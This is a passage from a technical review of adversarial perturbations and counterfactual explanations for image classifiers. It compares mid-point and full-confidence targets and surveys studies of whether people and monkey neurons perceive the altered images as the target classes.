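The two images should come from the same network, starting photograph, loss and step size, and the researcher should record the network's actual probability for each. The harder part is to tell more of the same change from a different change. One measure is an angle. Let δ₁ be the change from the starting image to the mid-point, and δ₂ the further change from there to full confidence. Then

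cos θ = (δ₁ · δ₂) / (‖δ₁‖ ‖δ₂‖).

At 0° the second stretch continues in the same direction as the first. At 90° its pixel changes have no component in that direction, and beyond 90° they partly undo the first stretch.

Comparing the mid-point perturbation, δ₁, with the full-confidence one, δ₁ + δ₂, would understate the difference, because the full-confidence perturbation includes the mid-point one. If the two stretches had lengths of 2.0 and 2.3, as in the linear example, but lay at right angles, these perturbations would be only 49° apart, even though nothing in the second stretch continues the first. Two random directions in 150,528 dimensions are almost always within a degree of a right angle, so even a 60° angle between the stretches would indicate a strong connection.

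Two changes to an image can be at right angles and still look similar to a person. If a program draws a stripe and later thickens it by a pixel on each side, the two changes are at right angles because they affect different pixels, but a viewer would call the second more of the same. The researcher should therefore also scale δ₁ up to the length of the full perturbation, compare the two by eye, and run the scaled version through the network. If it also reaches 0.99, whatever else the full-confidence image contains was not necessary for that score.

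An enlarged perturbation may not keep the image in the target class. *Multi-attacks* (2023) describes a single perturbation for a photograph of an aeroplane. Adding it once changes the label to class 111, adding it twice gives class 222, and so on up to class 555 at five times. The labels also hold between whole multiples, so they do not depend on an exact size. The perturbation was optimised to behave this way, so it shows that this is possible but not that it is typical.

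### Equal steps of probability

*Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration* (Singla, Pollack and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system for following a picture across the decision boundary. The system turns one picture into a series in which the classifier's probability rises by a fixed amount at each step. It is a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network makes pictures and a discriminator network learns to tell them from real ones. An encoder compresses the original picture into a code, and the generator makes a new picture from that code and a target probability. Training penalises the generator when the discriminator identifies its picture as generated, when the classifier's probability differs from the target, and when reversing the change does not restore the original.

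Singla and colleagues explained classifiers that detect smiling faces, young faces, and enlarged hearts in chest X-rays. They measured heart size by using another network to outline the heart in each picture, and the average size rose with the requested probability. For heart size, at least, requesting a higher probability gives more of the same change.

However, the high-confidence hearts may not have been typical. Singla and colleagues compared average heart size in generated X-rays that the classifier scored above 0.9 with that in real X-rays in the same range. The p-value they report is below 0.01, which points to a difference, although they concluded that the averages did not clearly differ. For healthy hearts, with scores below 0.1, the p-value was above 0.01.

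The pictures also scored worse for realism at the two ends of the range. For smiles, the FID was 46.9 for pictures above 0.9, 56.3 for those below 0.1 and 35.8 for the whole range. For X-rays, the figures were 82.9, 84.8 and 58.1. This is weak evidence that the extremes are less realistic, because FID tends to be higher for smaller samples and each end has fewer pictures than the whole range. The paper gives no separate figure for pictures near 0.5.

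The change was easier to see over a wider range. When crowd workers judged which of two pictures showed the younger person, the majority was right for 94% of pairs from opposite ends of the series and 73% of pairs chosen without that restriction. For smiles, the figures were 89.5% and 66%.

The same increase in probability takes a larger rise in the logit gap near full confidence than near the mid-point. Going from 0.4 to 0.5 takes a rise of 0.4, while going from 0.89 to 0.99 takes 2.5. A viewer could therefore see little change in the middle of a series and a lot near its end, even if the picture changes at a constant rate as the gap grows. *DISSECT* (2021) also points out that the method finds only one way of switching the classifier's answer, so a feature that stays the same throughout the series may still be able to switch it.

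### Ears and brightness across the boundary

In *Linking in Style*, Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024) followed changes in a network's activations rather than fixed steps in probability. They studied a ResNet-50, which represents each picture by 2,048 activations just before it computes the logits. To turn activations into pictures, they used StyleGAN-XL, a generator trained on all the ImageNet classes. They generated 5,000 pictures per class, recorded the classifier's activations for each picture, and fitted a linear regression from the activations to the generator's internal code.

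To turn a pug into a Chihuahua, their program looks for a change in the activations that makes

−(Chihuahua logit) + 0.6 · (pug logit) − 10 · (similarity)

as small as possible. The similarity is the cosine between the generator's codes before and after the change, and it helps to preserve the individual dog. The search ends when the classifier labels the new picture a Chihuahua, or after 2,000 steps.

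Wehrheim and colleagues also measured what changed in the pictures. They labelled the dog's parts by hand in five pictures per class and trained a small network to find nine kinds of part, including ears, eyes, head, body and legs. They then computed each part's area, brightness, smoothness, elongation and angle, and averaged the results over many pictures.

Pictures just before and just after the boundary were visually indistinguishable, although the probability of the target class jumped between them. Two standard measures of the difference between images also changed smoothly there. The individual parts were more informative:

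- Between pug and Chihuahua, the area of the ears grew continuously, while luminance levelled off after the boundary.
- Between Border Collie and Chihuahua, the luminance of the head, eyes and body rose around the boundary.

Wehrheim and colleagues measured legs in the same way and found single units in the network that mainly affect legs, but the trends they describe along these two paths concern ears and luminance. On the first path, a Chihuahua at full confidence would have larger ears than one at the mid-point and about the same luminance.

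A steadily rising logit gap is enough to explain the jump in probability, but the levelling off of luminance is harder to interpret. Wehrheim and colleagues describe the change in activations as linear, and their regression is linear too, so the generator's code should move in a straight line. If it does, luminance levels off because of how the generator turns the codes along that line into pictures, and the classifier may still respond to brightness. Brightening the finished picture and checking the logits would test whether it does.

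The method has so far worked only on generated pictures, and the classes were closely related dog breeds. It can show fine distinctions between breeds, but a path from a dog to a car might look very different.

### The boundary as a mirror

A comparison of the two targets for the same pictures and networks is possible with results from Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Looking in the Mirror*. Their method, Mirror-CFE, uses the fact that a network's last layer is linear, so the boundary between two classes is flat in the space of the features that enter it. Let z be the features of a picture, w the difference between the two classes' weights and b the difference between their constant terms. The logit gap is then g = w · z + b, and the method moves the features along the line

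z(k) = z − 2k · g · w / ‖w‖²,

with k running from 0 to 1. Substituting z(k) into the formula for the gap gives (1 − 2k) · g. At k = 0.5 the gap is zero, so the features lie on the mirror. At k = 1 the gap is −g, and the features are the reflection of the original.

The reflection, at k = 1, swaps the network's confidence in the two classes. If the network classifies a picture as a T-shirt rather than a pullover with 98% confidence, it classifies the reflection as a pullover with 98% confidence. If the original confidence is only 70%, so is the reflection's, so k = 1 is not always a full-confidence target.

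Chowdhury and colleagues trained a generator to turn each z(k) into a picture. At first they rewarded it only for staying close to the original, and it learned to change the classifier's prediction with imperceptible noise. They then added a rule that relative distances between pictures should roughly match those between their features. For example, if the features are halfway between those of the original and those of a real pullover, the picture should be about equally far from the original and the pullover picture.

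The generator also receives fine detail from the classifier's earlier layers, and a mask limits where the generator can alter the picture. The mask allows changes over a larger area as k increases, which may partly explain why a high-confidence picture shows changes in more places.

Chowdhury and colleagues report results for the first picture past the boundary and for the reflection. The pixel change is the average absolute difference from the original. FID values can be compared only within a row.

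| Pictures | Pixel change, first past boundary | Pixel change, reflection | FID, first past boundary | FID, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.16 | 0.26 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Clothing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.80 | 4.40 |
| Blood cells | 0.05 | 0.14 | 86.0 | 132.9 |
| Faces, mouth closed or slightly open | 0.08 | 0.08 | 8.78 | 8.97 |

In feature space, the reflection is about twice as far from the original as the mirror is. The pixel change grew by a factor of 1.6 for digits, 2.1 for clothing and 2.8 for blood cells. Realism got worse for clothing and blood cells but not for digits. For faces, the pixel change stayed at 0.08, probably because most of it comes from imperfect copying of the face rather than from changes to the mouth. Pictures made by a simplified version of the method differed from the originals by 0.07, even though only 3% of them reached the target class.

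The first pictures past the boundary showed small, meaningful changes to the strokes for digits. Most of those for clothing looked like adversarial examples, but a T-shirt being changed into a pullover already had sleeves. The blood cell also looked like an adversarial example. More of the target's features became visible closer to the reflection.

Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that changes early in the series are the most critical and that later ones are "good to have". The sleeves fit this reading, but another of their examples fits it less well. In the series that corrects a 4 the network had misclassified as a 9, the top of the digit bends upwards only when k is nearly 0.8. The network's confidence in the 4 rises sharply at that point, so an important visible change came well after the mid-point.

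To detect adversarial examples, the researchers blurred the pictures and checked whether the classifier still gave the target label. It did for 99% of the first pictures past the boundary, for both clothing and blood cells, even though several of these had looked adversarial to the researchers. Blurring removes fine noise but can leave a faint, smooth change intact, so a picture can keep the target label after blurring without being meaningful.

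### Keeping the edits realistic with diffusion models

More recent methods mostly use diffusion models. Adding noise to a perturbed photograph and then removing it with the model tends to erase faint patterns that do not occur in real photographs. A change that looks like a real smile is more likely to survive.

Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *FiRe*, use a related model that predicts a clean picture in a single step. They start from a blend of 60% photograph and 40% random noise, and then repeat the following steps up to 15 times:

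1. Find the pixels of the current clean picture that most affect the target class, and mark the region around them. For smiles on small face pictures, the program starts from the top 5% of pixels.
2. Compute the gradient towards the target class, with penalties for other changes, and adjust the noisy blend within the regions marked so far.
3. Predict a new clean picture from the blend, and restore the original photograph outside the current region.
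4. Stop if the classifier gives the target class a probability of at least 0.85.

After the first round, the strength of each adjustment is proportional to (0.85 − p) / 0.85, so it falls to zero as the probability p approaches the target of 0.85.

On celebrity portraits 256 pixels wide, the method changed the classifier's answer about smiling in 99.9% of cases. The FID (lower is better) was 1.98, compared with 2.51 for the best earlier method, and an average of 1.22 unrelated attributes changed per face. On chest X-rays, the method changed the classifier's answer about pacemakers every time, with an FID of 17.4 compared with 22.0. On the portraits, only 87.3% of the smile edits succeeded with 20% noise, and the FID rose to 12.6 with 80% noise.

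Zeng and colleagues also tested their method without the stopping rule. FID rose from 1.98 to 3.47 and the number of unrelated changes from 1.22 to 1.42, while a score for the shift in the classifier's output improved only from 0.62 to 0.66. Much of the damage may come from redrawing the picture with a new mask each time rather than from pushing the confidence higher, because this version kept the formula that sets the strength of each adjustment to zero whenever p is above 0.85.

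### Details the classifier never used

A realistic picture can mislead a viewer about the classifier, because the generator has to add details that the classifier doesn't determine. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) warn that viewers may mistake these details for features the classifier relies on. They therefore use a heat map to choose which region may change, and discard the classifier's gradient everywhere else.

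That restricts where new details can appear, but the details could still come from the generator rather than the classifier. The generator is Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, which receives the target class as a prompt. In one example, an Egyptian cat becomes a Persian cat with longer, fluffier fur, which Stable Diffusion could draw from the prompt alone. Running the same program with the classifier's gradient switched off would show how much of the fur depends on the classifier.

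A method can also leave out details that the classifier uses. In *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) penalize changes to features that merely correlate with the label, while acknowledging that the classifier may rely on them. They want the method to suggest changes that would make sense in the real world, but the resulting image could leave out something important that the network has learned. For example, if a wolf classifier detects snow, the method would try to leave the snow unchanged.

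Singla and colleagues tested whether their system would reveal a planted bias by training one smile classifier on data in which every smiling face was male, and another on balanced data. When the system removed smiles, the apparent gender changed in 35% of pictures for the biased classifier and 8% for the balanced one. When it added smiles, the figures were 12% and 7%. The series revealed the bias, although most individual pictures showed no change of gender. Singla and colleagues add that a GAN trained on biased pictures would reproduce the bias, so a change of gender is informative only if the generator's training data were balanced.

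Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, argue that realism is not enough, even when the generator adds nothing misleading. A classifier's output varies irregularly even among realistic pictures, and a search for the smallest change that flips its answer may find one of these small irregularities. They therefore train a copy of the classifier that responds more smoothly, and follow the copy's gradient until the original classifier changes its answer. They compared this approach with three earlier diffusion-based methods.

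One test tried the edits on another copy of the classifier, trained from a different random start. An edit that relies on an irregularity in the original should fail on this copy. For blond hair, 97.8% of the new method's successful edits also worked on the copy, compared with 52% to 80% for the earlier methods. For smiles, one earlier method did better, with 98.0% against the new method's 92.6%. The test may favour the new method, because both use copies trained to imitate the original.

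A test with a known answer avoids this problem. Bender and colleagues made pictures of a square on a plain background whose brightness was correlated with the square's. The classifier was supposed to judge the square but learned to rely mainly on the background. The new method changed the background about as often as it should have. One earlier method flipped the classifier's answer for 32% of the pictures, but the background was never the main change in its edits, so they pointed to the wrong feature.

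In another experiment, a simulated user saw the edited pictures, recognised the classifier's mistake and corrected its training data. Retraining removed 93% of the classifier's errors when the user saw the new method's pictures, compared with at most 9% for the earlier methods.

These experiments also support using a generator. When Bender and colleagues removed the diffusion model from their method, the share of edits to the square pictures that worked on the second copy fell from 96.1% to 41.4%. The generator evidently helped the search avoid peculiarities of one network, as well as making the pictures look better.

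### What each target is good for

A mid-point target is better for finding the smallest change that alters the network's answer. That change can be meaningful, like the sleeves on the T-shirt, or invisible, as in the near-identical dogs. The resulting image also shows where the class ends for that network, although many other nearby points on the boundary would do so equally well.

The position of the boundary depends partly on the network's last layer. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) measured how often a search over features instead of pixels, within a fixed distance, could change a classifier's answer. For handwritten digits, the search's success rate differed by 65 percentage points between two networks whose accuracy differed by one point. Retraining only the last layer also changed the results, with little effect on accuracy. Two networks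 with the same features can therefore have different mid-point images.

Gemou and colleagues also distinguish cases where the classifier's answer changes near real examples of the target class from cases where it changes in a region with few such examples. A mid-point image can therefore be close to the original photograph but unlike any real picture, including those of the target class.

A full-confidence target gives more stable results. *Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (2026) compares targets of 0.50 and 0.85 on four benchmarks, using numerical features instead of images. The examples made for 0.85 lay further from the boundary and were much more likely to keep their new label when the researchers disturbed the input. Carlini and Wagner similarly found that high-confidence images more often fool a second network. A full-confidence target is also more likely to produce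 a visible change, as the blood cells and most of the clothing suggest.

The disadvantages of a full-confidence target have uneven support:

- **Exaggeration:** The pug's ears kept growing after the label had changed. A viewer who saw only the last picture might conclude that the network requires ears of that size.
- **Repeated parts:** Akhtar and colleagues noticed that the target's most prominent features were repeated in perturbations made to move a whole class of photographs. Nguyen and colleagues found that removing extra copies of an element often lowered the confidence slightly. Neither study compared the two targets, so it is an inference that repetition increases after the mid-point. It is a likely one, since a program that continues to raise the score has a reason to add copies.
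- **Leaving the range of real images:** Mackowiak and colleagues observed this directly when they pushed an attack to its limit. The reflections of clothing and blood cells were less realistic than the first pictures past the boundary, but those of digits were not, so the loss is not inevitable at moderate confidence.

A third option is to let real data determine how far to go. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) breaks a network's representation of a picture into components and moves one of them to the highest or lowest value found in the data. It uses the boundary only to check whether the answer would change. This limits exaggeration, because no component goes beyond its observed range. Often a single component cannot change the answer within that range, so the method lowers one component and raises another at the same time. Each value still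 occurs in the data, but the combination may not.

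## Whether people see the target concept in the images

In most of the studies described so far, the researchers themselves judged whether an altered picture resembled its target class. They knew which class to look for, which makes a resemblance easier to find. Other researchers have shown such pictures to people who did not know the target class and recorded their answers.

Nearly all of these experiments use a forced choice, in which participants must pick one of the answers offered even if they see nothing. Pure guessing is right half the time with two answers and one time in 48 with 48 answers. A score above this chance level shows that the picture contains information about the target that people can use, but not that they would name the target unprompted.

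A correction for guessing makes scores from different tasks easier to compare. Suppose that a participant recognises the target in a share s of the pictures and guesses among n answers for the rest. The expected score is

p = s + (1 − s) / n.

When people choose between two answers, a score of 52% corresponds to recognising the target in 4% of the pictures, and a score of 74% to recognising it in 48%. This correction for guessing assumes that people either recognise the target or guess at random. But people can often rule out some answers without recognising the target, so the correction tends to overstate recognition.

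### Guessing a network's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, ran eight experiments with about 200 online participants each, except the last, which had 400. In most of them, they told participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess what those answers were. The pictures, which included the fooling images of Nguyen and colleagues, came from earlier researchers who had not designed them with human vision in mind. The pictures had no common perturbation budget. The fooling images were not altered photographs, some of the handwritten digits had up to 14% of their pixels changed, and some photographs had a patch near the border that covered about 2% of the picture.

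Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants scored above chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate participants' average agreement with the network.

| Pictures | Choice | Chance | Average agreement | Participants above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 74% | 98% |
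| Same patterns | Network's first or second choice | 50% | 62% | 91% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2% | 10% | 88% |
| Same patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| Evolved static | Eight pictures for one label | 12.5% | 29% | 81% |
| Altered digits | Nine digits, excluding the original | 11% | 16% | 89% |
| Photographs with a small patch | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 73% | 87% |
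| Objects with an altered surface | Network's label or a random one | 50% | 60% | 83% |

The last two columns give very different impressions. With 48 labels and 48 pictures, participants who matched the network on at least two pictures counted as above chance, and so did half of those who matched it on one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of blindfolded participants would pass this test. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on as many as half of the pictures.

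The first and third rows use the same patterns, so comparing them shows how people reached their answers. If participants had recognised the target in 48% of the patterns, as the formula suggests for the first row, they would also have scored about 50% with 48 labels, but they scored 10%. Most of their success with two labels must therefore have come from elimination. For example, an orange-yellow blob is more likely to be a bagel than a pinwheel, but many other things are also orange-yellow.

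Dujmović and colleagues tested this explanation with 200 participants and ten of the patterns. One pattern, which the network labeled a volcano, contained a fluorescent orange curve. For this pattern, half of the participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. The other half chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can have a glowing orange curve. Across the ten patterns, participants chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were competing labels; chance was 25%. The network had chosen from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

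Another of their experiments comes closest to testing a full-confidence perception visualization from an ordinary network. They started from random pixels and followed the gradient until the network gave the target class more than 99% confidence. The 200 participants saw three of these images next to five photographs of the target class, and picked the image that they thought contained the target. For both networks tested, participants agreed with the network one time in three, the rate expected by chance, and agreement was not reliably higher for any single image. These images had no smoothing, so the result does not apply to the multi-resolution or averaged images from ordinary networks.

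Agreement among networks did not make the pictures more meaningful to people either. Dujmović and colleagues selected 20 evolved patterns to which at least nine out of ten networks gave the same label. When participants chose between that label and others, they picked it slightly less often than expected by chance.

Zhou and Firestone did not think their participants had truly recognised most of the pictures. They distinguish between looking like something and looking to be that thing. For example, people can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. A classifier that must choose a label cannot indicate which of the two it is reporting, and neither can a participant in a forced-choice task. The journal version of *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019) is slightly more cautious than the 2018 text, and adds that there may be other reasons to doubt that people and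 machines are similar.

### Slight changes to photographs

People usually see a slightly altered photograph of a cat as a cat, which can hide any weaker effect of the alteration. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, made the task harder by showing each picture for only 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a rapid series of random black-and-white patterns. Their 38 participants chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The perturbations changed pixel values by up to 32 out of 255. The researchers computed them on ten networks at once, each with an added layer that blurs the picture roughly as the eye does.

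The control images had the perturbation added upside down, which preserves its size and texture but breaks its alignment with the picture. Participants made more mistakes with the upright perturbation, although the difference was only borderline for spiders and snakes. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with the same design and number of participants, in which the upright perturbation increased mistakes by 4 to 9 percentage points.

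A perturbation can cause mistakes without resembling the target if it covers the details that distinguish a cat from a dog. Veerabadran and colleagues found some sign of this when 50 people sorted cats and dogs with no time limit. The participants were wrong 13.5% of the time with the upright perturbation and 8.9% with the flipped one.

Elsayed and colleagues used a better test, in which neither of the answers offered was correct. For instance, they might perturb a photograph of an aeroplane towards "dog" and offer only "cat" and "dog" as answers. A perturbation that only hid parts of the aeroplane would not favour either animal. With perturbations of up to 40 levels, participants chose the target more than half the time for all three pairs of classes.

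Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and reduced the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. In each of three experiments, with nearly 400 online participants, people saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a named class. The experiments differed in how the researchers had altered the two versions:

- **More and less like the true class.** One version of a cat photograph raised the networks' confidence in "cat" and the other lowered it. Participants might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
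- **Upright and mirrored.** One version had a perturbation towards a wrong class, and the other had the same perturbation reversed left to right. Participants might have picked the more distorted picture, although a separate check suggested that they did not.
- **Two wrong classes.** One version of an omelette leaned towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". The same two pictures drew different answers depending on whether the question was about cats or trucks, so neither sharpness nor distortion can explain the result. However, participants may have interpreted such a strange question in different ways.

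Participants chose the expected picture more often than chance in all three experiments. Averaged over the four sizes, the difference was 3 to 5 percentage points in the first experiment and 5 to 7 points in the other two. With shifts of only 2 levels, participants in the omelette experiment chose the expected picture 52% of the time. A network not used to make the perturbations made the expected choice 85.3% of the time.

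In a Google DeepMind post about the study, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) write that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. The perturbation therefore contains a trace of the target that influences people's choices, but they still see an omelette. The design can detect this trace because both pictures show the same omelette, so recognising the omelette does not help people choose.

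People seem to recognize the target concept partly from the edges in the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues compared perturbations from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the picture, with ones from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the picture directly. Participants clearly preferred the self-attention versions as examples of the target class. Those perturbations followed the outlines in the photograph more closely. Participants also tended to choose the picture whose perturbation had stronger edges, although this correlation was weak (0.16).

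### Neurons in the monkey brain

A perturbation might affect the visual system without changing what a person reports. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2020) looked for effects on both neural responses and people's reports in *Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation*. They altered human faces to look like monkey faces and vice versa, recorded from face-selective neurons in two monkeys, and asked people to categorise the same pictures with no time limit. To interpret the recordings, they trained a simple classifier to tell human from monkey faces using only the neurons' responses. It was right about 98% of the time on unaltered faces.

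The perturbations came in ten sizes, with typical changes of 14 to 28 brightness levels per pixel value. Perturbations computed on 14 networks at once had essentially no effect on the neurons or on people, even at the largest size. CycleGAN, a network that learns to translate pictures from one category to another, was the most successful at turning human faces into monkey faces. At the largest size, the neurons' responses to 21% of these faces looked like responses to monkey faces, compared with 19% for perturbations computed on a network fitted to the neurons. Turning the CycleGAN changes upside down only lowered their figure to 16%, so much of their effect on the neurons did not depend on alignment with the face. In the opposite direction, blending monkey faces with aligned human faces made the neurons' responses to 69% of them look like responses to human faces.

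A robust network was better at finding small image changes that strongly affect the neurons. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's object-recognition pathway. They fitted a robust network to the responses, used it to compute perturbations, showed the monkey the altered pictures and refitted the network to the new responses. They repeated this over six days. At the smallest perturbation size, the effect on the neurons nearly tripled between the second day and the sixth.

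Each site responded more strongly to some classes of photograph than to others. A perturbation with an average L2 length of 4.0 was enough to make a site respond as strongly to a picture from its least preferred class as to one from its most preferred class. Spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel picture, this changes each value by less than three brightness levels. At a length of 10, the sites fired about 310 times a second, compared with 216 for their most preferred classes. But the altered pictures usually did not look like those classes, so a picture that strongly activates a neuron need not show what it normally responds to.

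In a separate test, 50 people tried to tell whether two briefly shown pictures were identical. For perturbations of length 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The neurons responded even to changes this small. They were about a tenth as sensitive as units near the output of an ordinary network, but slightly more sensitive than the corresponding units of robust networks. Their true sensitivity may be higher, because the fitted network only approximates them. Guo and colleagues suggest that human vision may nevertheless seem so stable because later processing corrects the errors, or because people are easier to mislead than anyone had shown.

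### Perturbations from robust networks

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested the second explanation with 119 online participants. Each picture appeared for 200 milliseconds with no mask afterwards, and participants then chose among nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The original category was always one of the options. The researchers perturbed the same photographs using an ordinary ResNet-50 and three robust versions, each trained with a different perturbation budget.

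With perturbations of L2 length 30 from the robust network trained with a budget of 3, about 90% of participants' answers no longer named the original category. When the perturbation targeted a particular category, participants chose that category 60% of the time. Random clicking would give 11%, and someone who saw only the original animal would choose the target even less often. Perturbations of any size up to 30 from the ordinary network had very little effect on participants' answers and did not move them towards the target.

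This is consistent with the small effects that Veerabadran and colleagues found with ordinary networks. Their participants compared two versions of the same photograph, whereas Gaziv and colleagues' participants could answer with the animal in the original photograph, and a faint trace of another class was not enough to change that answer. The size of the perturbations does not explain the difference between the networks, since Gaziv and colleagues used the same range of sizes for each.

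A length of 30 is less than a quarter of the typical distance between two photographs, but spread evenly it still changes each value by about 20 brightness levels. Guo and colleagues, discussing earlier studies, point out that with an L2 budget above 20 one can mislead people simply by pasting in a picture of the target object. As a comparison with their method, Gaziv and colleagues blended in photographs of the target category. This had no effect up to a length of 30, but blending, unlike pasting, spreads the change over the whole picture. With their best network, participants chose the target more than 10% of the time only once the length reached 9, so some influence appears well below the length at which pasting works.

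Perturbations had to be about twice as large to cause as many errors in people as in a second robust network of the same type. Training the networks with a larger perturbation budget did not always strengthen the effect on people. The effect was much stronger with a budget of 3 than with 1, but slightly weaker with 10 than with 3.

When the researchers started from random noise instead of a photograph, participants chose the target 70% of the time, the highest rate for any kind of starting picture. But the images were often unconvincing for some categories. Even a poor likeness can lead participants to choose the target from the nine answers, because the noise contains no animal to compete with it.

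Gaziv and colleagues also tried something close to a mid-point target by perturbing photographs towards two categories at once, such as frog and bird or primate and fish, with equal target probabilities. The loss also rewarded high logits for both categories, to discourage images with features of neither. The results fell short of the ideal, in which each category would receive half of the answers, but the images often combined recognisable features of both animals, and not just by placing them side by side.

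### Images between two digits

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering and Manipulating Human Perceptual Variability*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied mid-point images on a much larger scale. They tested whether people disagree about handwritten digits that lie on a network's decision boundary. Images made without a model of real digits were too noisy, and people's answers to them were nearly random. So they used a diffusion model trained on MNIST, and used a classifier's gradient to correct the image at each of its 50 steps.

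The researchers made 20,000 images. For half of them, the target was equal probabilities for two digits, such as 3 and 7, from a single network, and the researchers kept only images in which both probabilities were above 0.4. The other half were made with two networks that disagreed. One had to classify the image as a 3 and the other as a 7, each with a probability above 0.9, so the image fell on opposite sides of the two networks' decision boundaries.

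The images also had to look like digits. In a preliminary experiment, 276 people judged whether about 20,000 generated images were digits at all. A network trained on their answers then helped steer the diffusion model, so human judgement influenced the images before the main experiment began.

In the main experiment, 400 people each classified 500 images as a digit from 0 to 9, with no time limit. The researchers excluded 154 participants who scored below 70% on check questions. The paper's appendix reports that 19,952 images and 123,000 trials from 246 participants remained, while its abstract and itemised count give 19,943 images and 116,715 trials. By either count, each image received about six answers.

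Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers named either of the two target digits and each digit received at least 10%. They called an image biased if it met only the first condition. Successes and biased images together made up nearly 80% of the total. But people largely agreed about the biased images, so the combined figure does not measure disagreement. An image with six answers can also count as a success because of a single dissenting answer, which might be a slip.

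How much people disagreed depended on the pair of digits. More than 35% of the images were successes for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but fewer than 3% were for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. A classifier can be undecided between any two digits, but people seem to disagree only when the shape could plausibly be either. People also took longer to judge the images they disagreed about.

People disagreed more often about images that two networks confidently classified as different digits than about images on which a single network was tied between two digits. This may be because a single network can reach a tie through some peculiarity of its own, while an image that two networks confidently classify differently has to contain strong evidence for both digits.

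The choice of network also made a large difference. When two networks disagreed about an image, people chose the same digit as the network nearly 60% of the time for two convolutional networks, but only about 30% of the time for a multi-layer perceptron, a simpler design with no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours. One of the convolutional networks and the perceptron were almost equally accurate on ordinary digits (98.2% and 98.3%). All the networks used the same diffusion model and the same test of whether an image looked like a digit, so most of the difference must come from what they had learned.

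### Predicting and steering individual answers

Six people may disagree because they draw the boundary between 3 and 7 in different places, or because each of them is unsure and guesses. Distinguishing these explanations requires checking whether a person's answers are predictable. Wei and colleagues retrained their networks on the pooled answers, which raised the networks' prediction accuracy by about 20 percentage points. They then adjusted a copy for each participant, which added about 5 points and improved the predictions for 241 of the 246 people. Most of this gain came from the images that people disagreed about most.

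Before retraining, one convolutional network's uncertainty about the images barely correlated with people's (0.08). The correlation rose to 0.74 after the network was retrained on the pooled answers. It was low at first partly because many of the images were made so that this network would be confident while another network disagreed.

The researchers then used the individual networks to steer people's answers:

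1. In the laboratory, 18 participants each classified 500 images, and the researchers fitted a network to each person's answers.
2. For each of 18 pairs of participants, a program made about 180 images that one person's network classified as one digit and the other person's network as another.
3. Both members of the pair classified these images.

The share of images on which the two people split between the two target digits rose by only 3 percentage points from the first round. Among those images, the share on which each person gave the answer predicted for them rose by 12 points. The individual networks increased disagreement only slightly, but they better predicted who would give which answer. Random guesses would not be predictable this way, so at least some of the disagreement reflects lasting differences between people. These could include differences in how the digits look to them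 and habits of answering, such as choosing 7 whenever in doubt.

Nearly everyone gave the same answer for the biased images, even though a network had no clear classification for many of them or two networks classified them differently. The boundary that people share therefore differs from the networks' boundaries around these images.

Wei and colleagues repeated the experiment with images of the nine animal categories that Gaziv and colleagues used, this time starting from two CLIP-based classifiers that disagreed. People disagreed more readily about these images than about digits, especially between bird and monkey, crab and insect, and frog and turtle.

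### Faces between two emotions

Facial expressions are more ambiguous than digits, and people may disagree about them even in ordinary photographs. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar method to six emotions in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*: surprise, fear, disgust, happiness, sadness and anger. A diffusion model produced a numerical description of a face, while the gradient from an emotion classifier steered the description towards two emotions at once. A second diffusion model turned the description into a picture without guidance from the classifier.

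Because the second step could change the expression, the researchers kept only the finished pictures that scored higher on each of the two emotions than three-quarters of the faces in a standard collection of photographs. This requires strong signs of both emotions but not equal scores, so the pictures are only approximately mid-point images.

Of 100 online participants, 66 passed the check questions. They saw each face for 200 milliseconds and chose one of six emotions, giving 22,450 answers to 1,678 pictures, or about 13 per picture. Deng and colleagues counted a picture as a success if each target emotion received more than 25% of the answers and the two together received more than 60%. This is a stricter test of disagreement than the one for digits, since a single dissenting answer is not enough. Nearly 80% of the pictures were either successes or biased towards one of the two emotions.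 Random answering would give the two emotions a third of the answers. Showing the same people ordinary photographs of faces for 200 milliseconds would help separate the effect of the classifier's boundary from the difficulty of reading any expression so quickly.

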